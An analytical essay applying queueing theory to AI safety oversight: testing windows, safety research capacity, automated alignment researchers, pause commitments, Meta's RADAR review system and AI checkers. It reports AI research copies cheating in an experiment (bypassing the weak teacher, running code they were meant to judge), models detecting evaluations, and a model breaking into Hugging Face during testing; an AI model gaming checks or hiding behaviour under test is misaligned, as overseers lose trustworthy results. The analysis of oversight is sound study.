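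### How much time do testers get?

Pre-release testing is the safety work that most resembles a queue, because models arrive and a few groups must test them by a launch date. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with OpenAI's o3 in 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. With a record-setting model every 44 days, testing each for six months would mean about four under test at any time, by Little's law.

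Shorter tests can miss dangerous capabilities. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* cites a person familiar with GPT-4's testing who said that some were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had automated some of its tests and so needed less time.

Some outside testers described the same squeeze in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026). They had days to test where they used to have weeks, and they often shared a single connection to the model and quickly hit its usage limit. Harder tests also cost more. The head of EquiStamp, a testing company, said a client wanted a benchmark made of serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the exploit market.

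Calendar time is still a weak measure of how well anyone tested a model. An automated suite can do more in a day than a team used to do in a month, and a small improvement on an existing model may need less testing than GPT-4 did. The reports are also anecdotes from people who have reason to want more time.

Some tests can't go faster, however. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial with human participants to find out whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. The results were ambiguous, and Anthropic (2026) adds that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Even with no queue, testers would then be reporting on a model that its developer had already replaced.

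More access could help, but so far it depends on the companies. OpenAI said in September that outside groups could test its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Its chief executive promised "employee level" access, but the pilot programme looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with companies that admit them voluntarily.

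The deadline may also come before release. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organization Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during such a test. If Hobbhahn is right, the time from the end of training to launch is the wrong period to measure.

### How many people work on safety?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety research employed the equivalent of 600 full-time people in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. The number in non-technical work, such as policy and governance, grew from 100 to 500. The technical workforce therefore took three years to double, and the field as a whole took about two.

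These estimates depend heavily on who is counted. The analysis listed 25 people at CFI, an AI research centre in Cambridge, but a reader who works there replied that perhaps only a quarter of them worked on the risks of highly advanced AI. Another reader pointed to a large social science literature on AI governance. Headcounts also ignore productivity, which matters more now that AI tools can write code and run experiments for researchers.

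Safety papers and funding would be even weaker measures, and reliable totals for both are hard to find. AI makes papers easier to write, so a rising count might not mean more results. A company can also classify work as safety spending when the work mainly makes a product more reliable for customers.

### A race between two growth rates

Suppose that 10 new safety problems appear each month and that this rate doubles every 6 months. Researchers can solve 20 a month, and their capacity doubles every 12 months. After a year, the arrival rate has doubled twice and capacity once, so both are 40 a month. After two years, 160 problems arrive each month, researchers can solve 80, and about 350 are waiting.

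In general, if capacity starts at C and the arrival rate at P, and they double every T(C) and T(P) months, problems overtake capacity after

t = log₂(C/P) / [1/T(P) − 1/T(C)]

months, provided that problems grow faster. Several ways to postpone that date in the example look very different in practice:

| Change made at the start | Months until problems overtake capacity |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Capacity doubles at once | 24 |
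| Capacity quadruples at once | 36 |
| The arrival rate stays at 10 a month for six months, then grows as before | 24 |
| Capacity doubles every 9 months instead of 12 | 18 |
| Capacity doubles every 6 months | Never |
| Problems double every 12 months | Never |

Each doubling of capacity delays the crossing by another year but requires adding as many researchers as the field already has. Holding the arrival rate constant for six months also delays it by a year, because the rate would otherwise have doubled in that time. Preventing the crossing requires a lasting change in one of the growth rates, large enough to close the gap between them.

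At the measured growth rates, the formula gives opposite answers depending on how capability is measured. If problems multiply in step with METR's time horizon, they double every 131 days, while the number of technical researchers doubles every three years. Doubling the workforce would then delay falling behind by only about five months. But capabilities rise linearly on Epoch's index. If each point on the index brings the same number of new problems, the arrival rate is constant, and any research field that keeps growing will eventually catch up.

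Both scales describe largely the same models, and neither counts safety problems. Until someone estimates how many problems a given gain in capability creates, the trends show that models are improving quickly and that testers are short of time, but not that researchers are solving problems too slowly.

### Why safety problems are awkward items to count

Unlike pull requests, safety problems seldom have a clear end, and they differ much more in size. Some disappear because developers abandon the design that caused them. Others share a cause, so a single insight may solve dozens of them. A research field can therefore make little visible progress for years and then clear much of its backlog at once. A model with a constant service rate represents this pattern badly.

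Solving a problem can also bring new ones forward. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It made chatbots much more useful as products. The rework formula, 1/(1 − p), applies here too. If each solved problem speeds up capabilities enough to add 0.2 new ones, researchers have to solve 12.5 problems for every 10 that would have appeared anyway.

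Which safety problems remain unsolved may matter more than how many. Chan told Axios that models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated, which makes it hard to tell how they would behave elsewhere. If this problem stays unsolved, a model may pass tests for deception or sabotage only because it detected that it was being tested. Researchers could then believe they had solved 99 of 100 problems and be wrong about many of the 99. A backlog of one would be excellent in an ordinary queue, but in safety research it could be catastrophic if the remaining problem is the decisive one, and nobody can be sure in advance which one that is.

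### Can more researchers replace time?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of AI alignment, argues that adding people can't speed up some of the research. In his 2022 post *A note about differential technological development*, he supposes that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 split into four parts that each take 25 years of sequential work.

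Forty people could finish all this in 25 years, with one person on each of the four long parts and 36 on the rest, and four thousand people would take just as long. In queueing terms, hiring adds servers, which shortens the wait before work begins but not the time one job takes. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal in this example, even if it completes all 900 years of parallel work.

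Soares calls the example a simplification, but he thinks calendar time, which he calls serial time, is a key resource. He expects theoretical work to be the most serial, especially finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals. In the worst case, nobody can complete a half-finished theory until a new generation has grown up with it. Observing how existing models behave is much more parallel, since many people can do it at once.

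One reader objected that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, while engineering often speeds up when more people work on it, as in wartime. Another reader answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Once someone finds the right framework, a large workforce could help apply it.

Some serial work may also be impossible to start until capabilities advance. A reader mentioned research on image-recognition networks, which found that the internal features of small, shallow networks were hard to interpret but those of larger, deeper ones mostly made sense. If the same holds for parts of alignment, a delay would give researchers more time without the models they need to study. It may also be hard to tell which work is serial until people have tried much of it.

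The most hopeful reply is what one reader called "alignment escape velocity". Researchers would need only safety methods good enough for current AI systems, and those systems would then help them develop methods for the next generation before it arrives. This could work without a complete theory, but only if safety methods stay ahead at every step. The reader thought that in practice this would probably require developers to agree not to build systems more powerful than they knew how to align.

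AI could shorten the serial part as well. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. If AI systems could do every step of a 25-year sequence at five times human speed, the sequence would take five years. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* lists other ways AI systems doing research might exceed human limits. For example, they may improve their judgment about promising ideas much faster than people can, and developers could give them more varied ways of thinking than a human team has. But the essay is about AI research in general, so capability research would get the same advantages. Whether safety research gains on capability research depends on which has longer serial sequences.

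### Changing the order of discoveries

The growth model suggests slowing the arrival of problems, speeding up safety work, or both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this approach "differential technological development" in 2002, as Nielsen (2024) recounts in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. It means holding back dangerous technologies while accelerating those that make people safer, so that the safety technologies arrive first. This doesn't require slowing technology as a whole. *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes this from simply buying time, which allows more safety work of every kind before the deadline, including work on norms and institutions.

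The difference matters when a project advances both safety research and AI capabilities. Suppose a project completes four months' worth of safety research and brings AGI one month closer. If safety research is a single pool of work, the net gain is three months. But if all four months come from the parallel part, there is one month less to do the serial part, and none of it has been done. Soares therefore rejects the common argument that research is good on balance if it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. He thinks that in most such cases the research does more harm than good.

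One critic replied that effects on the arrival date are often small compared with other effects, such as changes in the attitudes of people who build AI, and asked Soares to quantify his claim. Others asked how his rule applies to scalable oversight, which is research on supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Several scalable oversight methods would improve capabilities if they worked well, but some alignment plans depend on them.

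The principle survives these objections, but they show that it is hard to apply. A funder can easily tell a bigger computer from a better safety test, but much of the research falls between the two. Two people who disagree about how much serial work remains can reach opposite conclusions about whether such a project should exist.

### AI systems that do safety research

Using AI to do safety research could permanently change how fast research capacity grows. If better models are also better safety researchers, capacity grows along with the problems. Anthropic gives this reason for its own work in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which calls automation increasingly important "to let safety research keep pace".

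Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a small version of the oversight problem, where a weak AI model has to train a stronger one. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up only as good as its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it reaches its full potential. Two human researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine copies ran experiments and shared their findings, and after five more days they reached 0.97. Their 800 hours of combined work cost about $18,000.

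The best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the copies had worked on. The second-best method made performance on coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. This was one test of one idea, so it doesn't rule out such methods working on large models. But Anthropic also observed that the copies tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

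They also cheated. One copy skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose the most common answer. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the result. The researchers understood the task well enough to notice these attempts and disqualify them.

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported success on problems closer to everyday safety work. Automated researchers based on Claude Opus 4.8 significantly reduced all ten known failures they worked on, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests, while largely preserving the target model's general abilities. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the automated researchers had not used, to longer simulated conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

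The AI researchers' best methods also beat those of 28 experienced human researchers. The humans had at most eight hours each, so the comparison is better evidence about speed and cost than about the limits of human ability. Still, giving the AI researchers human ideas as a starting point did not improve their results, which is harder to explain by a lack of time.

Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks already measure them. There are no such benchmarks for many of the problems that worry alignment researchers most, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. People have to judge the results on those problems, and they could miss mistakes or deception by an AI doing the research.

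Automating the measurable part would substantially delay the point at which incoming problems exceed human capacity, but wouldn't prevent it. If AI systems took over 80% of incoming problems in the growth example, people would have five times as much capacity for each remaining problem. Each doubling of that capacity delays that point by a year, so they would gain about 2.3 years. If the remaining problems kept doubling every six months, they would still overtake human capacity. Anthropic expects that the bottleneck in alignment research could shift from having ideas to evaluating them, so the outcome depends on how much of the evaluation people can safely hand to AI as well.

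### Pausing as admission control

Developers could also hold back new models until safety work catches up. Anthropic promised something like this in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original condition for a pause, which was that scaling "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". This is close to a stability condition for a queue, and the pause would work by halting arrivals.

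On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0 of the policy. It gave three main reasons. Capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, because researchers could not reliably determine whether a model had crossed them. The US government had shown little interest in safety rules. And a single company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that the highest standard of protection against theft by states is not currently possible and will probably require help from the national security community.

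Competition was also a reason. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

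The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which outside experts must review in certain circumstances. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

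As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. Many expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to seriously interfere with its business.

The growth model partly supports Anthropic's position. If three developers each cause a third of new safety problems and one of them stops for good, the arrival rate falls by a third. In the running example, this delays the crossing by only seven months, and by less if the other two take over its customers. A coordinated pause would delay it far more. But Anthropic's competitors were already racing in 2023, when it made the promise, and outsiders can't rely much on a commitment that lasts only until it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic also says the old policy pushed it to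 develop stronger safeguards. Public goals that it can miss without having to stop will probably push it less.

The ambiguity of thresholds is a better argument against the old design, because a conditional pause works only if someone can tell when the condition holds. A fixed delay largely avoids that problem. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a law barring developers from using a substantially more capable model internally, except for safety tests, until a set number of days after they register it with an auditor. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

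At the recent pace of one record-setting model every 44 days, a 90-day wait would put about two of them under test at any time, so testers would need enough staff and computing power for both. Developers could keep training during the wait, so the delay alone would not reduce the number of new models, but it would guarantee testers a minimum amount of time with each one. It could also slow capability research, because developers would have to use older AI systems for it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a much longer lag, allowing only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier to assist with AI research.

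In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes instead that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for internal research. He estimates that from late February to late September 2026, the models Anthropic used internally averaged about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index. His rule would let outsiders examine the models that companies use to build the next ones, but would also give companies a reason to release new models sooner, with even less time for testing.

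## How far can a fixed number of reviewers be stretched?

An organization that can't slow the flow of AI output or hire reviewers fast enough to match it can still change which items reviewers see, the order in which they see them, and who shares the work. It can also ask more of the people and programs that submit the items.

### Triage: Meta's RADAR

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one year, code changes per developer rose by 51% and the amount of code in each change submitted by a person roughly doubled, which implies about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

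Meta's response was RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that approves low-risk changes automatically and sends the rest to people. It treats changes differently depending on who or what wrote them:

| Author of the change | What Meta checks | Risk score required |
|---|---|---|
| Program that follows fixed rules | The program, once | None |
| AI, on a type of task with a good safety record | Each change | Safest 50% |
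| AI, other sources | Each change | Safest 20% |
| Person | Each change, and the author's role and experience | Safest 5% |

An AI-written change has to pass three checks. Fixed rules first exclude sensitive code, such as code covered by financial reporting law. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the change is to cause a failure in a live service, and the change must be among the safest 20% or 50%. Finally, a language model reads the code and must put every part of the change into a safe category, such as deleting unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug or security hole sends the change to a person. A change that passes all three enters the codebase after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

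When a human-written change passes, its author can usually ship it at once and a colleague reviews it afterwards. Changes that pass a stricter test can skip the later review too. Meta's divisions can set their own thresholds, and one effectively skips the risk score for AI-written changes.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them into the codebase. At its peak it reviewed 25,000 a day. Developers later reversed the changes it merged at a third of the rate of other changes, and those changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. The median review took 35% less time than a human review. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that changes reviewed by people took several times as long.

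The low rates of reversals and incidents are weak evidence that automatic approval is safe, because RADAR handles the changes that were least likely to cause trouble. At one setting, Meta's risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes cause 40% of the incidents, so a flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause one as an unflagged change. Sorting alone would produce that gap, even if every change got the same review. RADAR also rejects any change that the language model rates as risky, and it bars any type of AI task that caused an incident in the previous 60 days. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random.

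Meta's experts also examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This comes closer to showing whether human review would have helped, but it relies on hindsight and the company's own judgment. A better test would send human reviewers a random 5% of the changes that RADAR would otherwise approve, then compare the results. Because incidents are so rare, the test would need a very large number of changes, which Meta has.

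Triage saves reviewers less time than the number of items it removes suggests, because the safe items are often the quick ones. Suppose a reviewer gets 9 changes an hour, half of which take 2 minutes and half 10. If software approves all the quick ones, she has half as many changes to review, but her utilization falls only from 0.90 to 0.75. This still shortens the average wait from 39 minutes to 15. But if the amount of code per developer kept tripling every year, even halving the reviewers' work would offset only about seven months of growth.

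### Urgent items first

Items that still need a person don't have to wait in order of arrival. In a priority queue, the reviewer finishes the item she is working on and then takes the most urgent one in the line. Mitzenmacher (2019), in *Scheduling with Predictions and the Price of Misprediction*, gives the standard formula for the average wait. With two classes, exponential review times and ρ₁ for the utilization due to urgent items alone, it becomes

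wait (urgent) = ρ / [μ(1 − ρ₁)]

wait (routine) = ρ / [μ(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)]

An urgent item waits only for the review in progress and for other urgent items ahead of it. A routine item waits for everything ahead of it, and also for urgent items that arrive later and overtake it. For the reviewer who gets 9 items an hour and can finish 10, the average wait was 54 minutes in order of arrival. With priorities, it depends on how many items count as urgent:

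| Share of items marked urgent | Wait, urgent | Wait, routine |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 minutes | 66 minutes |
| 50% | 10 minutes | 98 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 193 minutes |

The average wait across all items is 54 minutes in every row, because changing the order doesn't add capacity. When a fifth of the items are urgent, they wait 47 minutes less on average, and the rest wait only 12 minutes longer. As people mark more items as urgent, each urgent item saves less time and everything else waits longer.

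Reviewing urgent items first can also hide an overload from a manager who tracks only those items. If 12 items arrive an hour and a fifth are urgent, the urgent ones still wait only about 8 minutes on average, while the routine backlog grows by 2 items an hour without limit.

Radiology provides real data, because several AI products now move scans with suspected emergencies to the front of the reading list. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) at the US Food and Drug Administration built a queueing model in which such products save the most time in busy, short-staffed departments. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, compared a related model with records from the University of Chicago. For patients with a blood clot in the lung, the average time to a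 first report fell from 69 minutes to 47 during working hours. On nights, weekends and holidays it fell only from 45 minutes to 42, which could be chance. The model had predicted savings of 30 minutes during working hours and 2 minutes at other times.

The match is encouraging, but the study compares two periods, and the later one, which began around the end of 2019, includes the pandemic. The researchers also had to exclude about a third of the scans because the recorded report times came before the scans had ended.

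### When the risk score is wrong

An urgent item with a low risk score goes to the back of the line. Suppose software recognizes 80% of urgent items and wrongly flags 10% of routine ones. With 9 arrivals an hour, a fifth of them urgent, recognized urgent items wait about 7 minutes and missed ones wait about 69. The average wait for urgent items is 19 minutes, compared with 54 without triage, but the one in five that the software misses wait longer than they would have without it.

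Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated this problem with data from a Hamburg hospital. The AI system missed 18% of collapsed lungs. These are the times from X-ray to report, in minutes:

| Order of reading | Collapsed lung, average | Collapsed lung, longest | Normal X-ray, average |
|---|---|---|---|
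| Order of arrival | 80 | 890 | 80 |
| AI priority | 36 | 1,178 | 114 |
| AI priority with a maximum wait | 39 | 979 | 114 |
| Perfect priority | 30 | 320 | 132 |

Using AI to prioritize X-rays more than halved the average wait for patients with collapsed lungs but lengthened their longest wait by almost five hours. A maximum-wait rule, which moves any X-ray that has waited too long to the front of the queue, removed most of that extra delay and added only about three minutes to the average wait for these patients. Making the AI system more sensitive, so that it missed only 5% of collapsed lungs, raised the longest wait to 1,293 minutes, probably because the system also flagged many more healthy patients, who then went ahead of the patients it missed.

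People also put urgent cases in the routine queue. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, a study of 848 cases in Wales, found 6 of 40 cancers there. At the slowest site, the median time to a report in that queue was 26 working days. In a simulation, the AI system moved all six cancers to the front.

A score also covers only the dangers its designers had in mind. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) models hospitals that use several triage products at once. Patients with the conditions these products are designed to detect can get faster reports, but patients with an equally urgent condition that no product covers may wait longer. Similarly, a team that ranks AI outputs by their resemblance to past incidents will put a new kind of failure near the end of the queue.

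Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024), in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, propose a better way to prioritize items using an imperfect classifier. Their rule weights the cost of delay by how often the classifier confuses each class with the others, whereas ordinary priority rules treat the predicted class as certain. If one in ten posts labelled "harmless" is really hate speech, all posts with that label move up somewhat. The cost of delay in their model also rises faster the longer an item waits, so older items move up the queue. They prove that this rule is close to optimal when the queue is near capacity.

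### One line or several?

Suppose two reviewers can each finish 10 items an hour and each gets 8. With separate lines, the average wait is 24 minutes. If they share one line and whoever is free takes the next item, the average wait falls to about 11 minutes, because neither reviewer sits idle while items wait for the other.

van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, give the formula for c reviewers with a shared line:

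wait = C / (cμ − λ)

The average wait is C, the probability that an arriving item finds every reviewer busy, divided by the reviewers' spare capacity. For two reviewers, the Erlang C formula gives C = 2ρ²/(1 + ρ), where ρ is utilization. At a utilization of 0.8, two reviewers have a C of 0.71 and a spare capacity of 20 − 16 = 4 items an hour. Ten reviewers at the same utilization have a C of 0.41 and a spare capacity of 20 items an hour, so their average wait is a little over a minute.

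Sunar, Tu and Ziya (2021) note that the benefit of pooling is well established when the reviewers and the jobs are identical and the jobs can't make decisions, such as leaving a long line. But expert reviewers are not identical, and if the two reviewers each know half of the code, a shared line gives each of them an unfamiliar item half the time. If unfamiliar items take 25% longer, utilization rises to 0.9 and the average wait to about 29 minutes, longer than with separate lines. If they take 50% longer, the shared line has no stable length. A sensible compromise is for each reviewer to take from the other's line only when her own is empty.

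Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, ran into this limit at Meta. In a randomized trial, they changed the software that suggests reviewers so that it favoured people with less work. Code authors accepted a suggested reviewer who had reasonable expertise, but otherwise looked further down the list for someone who knew the code.

When a team shares work, it can also happen that nobody takes responsibility for it. Many Meta developers sent their changes to a whole team for review. In another randomized trial, with about 12,500 authors, the software named one of the top three candidates to review each such change, which cut review time by 11.6% with no sign that reviewers were rushing. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* found a similar effect in a hospital emergency department between 2007 and 2010. Patients whose doctors had their own queues spent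 17% less time there than under a pooled system, and waited 9% less. Interviews suggested that doctors managed the flow of patients more actively when the patients were clearly theirs. It is therefore often best to keep a shared line but make a named person responsible for each item as early as possible.

### How much slack does a team need?

Pooling also lets a large team run safely at a higher utilization than a small one. Suppose the incoming work would keep R reviewers busy all the time. The square-root rule sets the size of the team at

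reviewers = R + β√R

where β sets how much waiting the organization accepts. With β at 1, about 22% of items have to wait in a large team. The square root appears because random arrivals make the number of items under review fluctuate by about √R.

| Work to be done (R) | Reviewers needed | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 67% |
| 25 | 30 | 83% |
| 100 | 110 | 91% |
| 400 | 420 | 95% |

A manager with a fixed team can use the table to find how much work the team can take on. Thirty reviewers can take on enough work to keep 25 busy, but only enough for 20 if they are split into five teams of six. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues compare the rule with two simpler ones. If a growing team keeps the same number of spare reviewers, eventually almost every item has to wait. Keeping the same percentage spare means that almost no item waits, but many reviewers are idle.

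*SARC* points out that a company has to plan staffing when it decides which of its AI agents' actions need human approval, because a stricter rule sends its reviewers more cases.

Spare capacity shortens the time a review team needs to recover from a surge. If 1,000 items arrive each hour and each reviewer handles 10, teams of 110 and 102 can both keep up on an ordinary day, and the smaller team saves eight salaries. If arrivals then rise by 20% for one eight-hour day, the team of 110 ends the day 800 items behind and catches up in one more day. The team of 102 ends it 1,440 items behind and needs nine working days to catch up, assuming no other surge comes in the meantime.

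The square-root rule covers only the ordinary randomness of arrivals around a known average, so it would not have predicted that surge. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) studies how to adjust the rule when demand varies more than expected. AI output can double when a company adopts a new tool, so many review teams will need more slack than the table suggests. The extra reviewers can work on audits, better tests or training, as long as they can drop that work when a surge comes.

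### What can a random sample catch?

Reviewers can also check a random sample of items and let the others through. This is the only remedy here that need not require more work as the volume of AI output grows. If 1% of outputs contain an error, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, whether the AI system produced 10,000 outputs or 10 million. A team can do very little work and still notice that quality has dropped, provided that its reviewers recognize the errors they see.

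Sampling measures the error rate but removes few of the errors. Out of 100,000 outputs with a 1% error rate, a sample of 300 contains about 3 of the 1,000 errors. If one of the 100,000 outputs would cause a disaster, the sample has a 0.3% chance of including it. Reviewers would have to check 95% of the outputs to have a 95% chance of catching it. Sampling suits errors that are frequent and individually tolerable, but it is close to useless against a single severe one.

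Random sampling works better against a source that repeats its mistakes. If an AI agent tries to cheat 20 times and reviewers check a random 5% of its work, they have a 64% chance of examining at least one attempt. Reviewers can improve the odds by checking risky items more often, but then they depend on the score used to identify those items.

The same problem affects tests before release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a deployed model may receive orders of magnitude more queries than its testers tried, so failures too rare to appear in testing can still occur in use. It introduces a way to forecast these failures from far fewer queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that such forecasts score each test input by how close it came to causing a failure, so near misses are informative even if nothing in the test fails. But if the scores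 on common inputs reveal little about rare ones, the rare failures can't be predicted from common inputs alone.

### Asking more of those who submit

The approaches so far take the incoming work as given. Admission control changes it. The most drastic form would be a pause in AI development, while milder forms impose limits, duties or prices on whoever submits the work.

Meta limits how many changes RADAR may land per day from each type of AI task. The default caps are low, and tasks with a good record can go up to 2,000 a day. Such caps stop one productive source from crowding out the rest. But each source needs to be tied to a responsible person or team, because otherwise anyone could get a fresh allowance by starting another AI agent. A cap on the number of items also encourages people to make each one larger.

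Smaller submissions shorten waits because a long review delays everything behind it. In the earlier example, where nine reviews in ten took 2 minutes and the tenth took 42, the average wait was 2 hours 15 minutes. If authors split each 42-minute item into seven 6-minute pieces and submit them at different times, the wait falls to about 22 minutes for the same total work. If all seven pieces arrive together, other people's items wait as long as before. Splitting can also make a harmful change look harmless in each piece, so somebody still has to review the whole.

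Authors can do part of the reviewer's work in advance. At Meta they submit a test plan that shows how they checked the change. Suppose this takes an author ten minutes and cuts the review from six minutes to four. The company uses more time in total, but for a reviewer who gets 9 items an hour, utilization falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the average wait from 54 minutes to 6. RADAR also accepts a person's change only if the author belongs to an on-call rota, the group that has to respond when something breaks. Being on call gives authors a reason to care about quality that an outside contributor or an AI agent lacks.

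Fees could make submitters take account of the delay they cause. When 9 items an hour reach a reviewer who can finish 10, one more item spends an average of an hour in the system but adds about nine hours to the combined delay of the others. At 5 arrivals an hour, it adds only 12 minutes. A fee based on this added delay would be high in busy periods and almost nothing in quiet ones. It could also pay for more reviewers, as drug companies' fees did at the FDA. However, a fee keeps out people who can't pay, including volunteers who report security flaws, and it hardly deters a company that expects to earn far more from the submission. Removing a reward also discourages submissions, but when curl stopped paying for reports, the accurate ones kept coming while the worthless ones nearly disappeared.

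### Where does the queue go next?

In the 1980s the management writer Eliyahu Goldratt popularized the theory of constraints, which treats any process as limited by its slowest stage. He advised managers to find that stage, get as much as possible out of it, make the other stages keep to its pace, and only then pay for more capacity. Then they have to start again, because some other stage is now the slowest.

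Suppose developers submit 200 changes a day, reviewers can handle 100, and the system that tests and merges approved code can handle 120. Doubling review capacity raises output by only 20%, to 120 finished changes a day, and adds 80 approved changes a day to the backlog waiting to be merged. Meta expected this problem and, according to Adams and colleagues, uses daily caps on AI tasks to keep any one task from flooding the commit queue, the line of approved changes waiting to enter the codebase.

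Faster review can make a company less safe if it moves the queue from changes awaiting review to incidents awaiting a fix. A change waiting for review can't yet harm anyone. Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes a day, one in 2,000 causes an incident, and its engineers can investigate and fix six incidents a day, which is enough for the five that occur. If faster review raises the number of merged changes to 15,000 and their quality stays the same, there are 7.5 incidents a day, and the company falls behind by 1.5 a day. The causes of the unresolved incidents are already in live products, where they can produce repeat incidents. A company should therefore make sure it can find and fix more failures before it approves more changes.

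## Can AI do the checking?

AI checking could ease the shortage of reviewers, because a company can run as many copies of an AI reviewer as it can pay for. Meta's RADAR already approves low-risk code without human review, and AI systems have started to do some safety research. But people still have to judge the items that an AI checker escalates, and nobody looks at the ones it passes.

Suppose 1,000 items arrive each day and people can judge 50. To keep the queue stable, the checker can escalate at most 5% of the items, and in practice slightly less. If arrivals double and the team stays the same size, that share has to halve to 2.5%.

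Halving the share is harder than it sounds, because the number of real errors doubles too. Suppose 2% of items contain an error and the checker escalates 90% of those. People can spend the rest of their time on false alarms, which are correct items that the checker escalates by mistake:

| Items per day | Largest share it can escalate | Real errors escalated | Room for false alarms | Highest false-alarm rate |
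|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 18 | 32 | 3.3% |
| 2,000 | 2.5% | 36 | 14 | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 1.7% | 54 | none | not possible |

When arrivals double, the false-alarm rate has to fall by more than three quarters. Above about 2,800 items a day, reviewing the real errors alone takes more time than people have. The company can then hire more people, let the checker reject items without human review, or make it less sensitive and accept that more errors get through.

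### When author and checker make the same mistakes

At 1,000 items a day, a checker that misses 10% of errors lets 2 of the 20 through. But the company may have measured that 10% on errors people planted, and an AI author makes different ones. Suppose similar models write and check the items, and half of the author's errors come from misunderstandings the checker shares. The checker misses all 10 of those and one of the other 10, so 11 errors get through instead of 2. People also receive only 9 real errors a day instead of 18, so their queue gets shorter even though more errors get through.

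Adding a second AI checker hardly helps. Write N for the number of items, p for the share with an error, s for the share of errors that come from blind spots common to the author and all checkers, and m for each checker's miss rate on the rest. If k checkers are otherwise independent, then

missed errors = N × p × [s + (1 − s) × m^k]

If the checkers share no blind spots, adding a second one cuts the number of missed errors from 2 to 0.2. If half of the errors fall in shared blind spots (s = 0.5), a second checker cuts the number only from 11 to 10.1, and adding more checkers can't bring it below 10.

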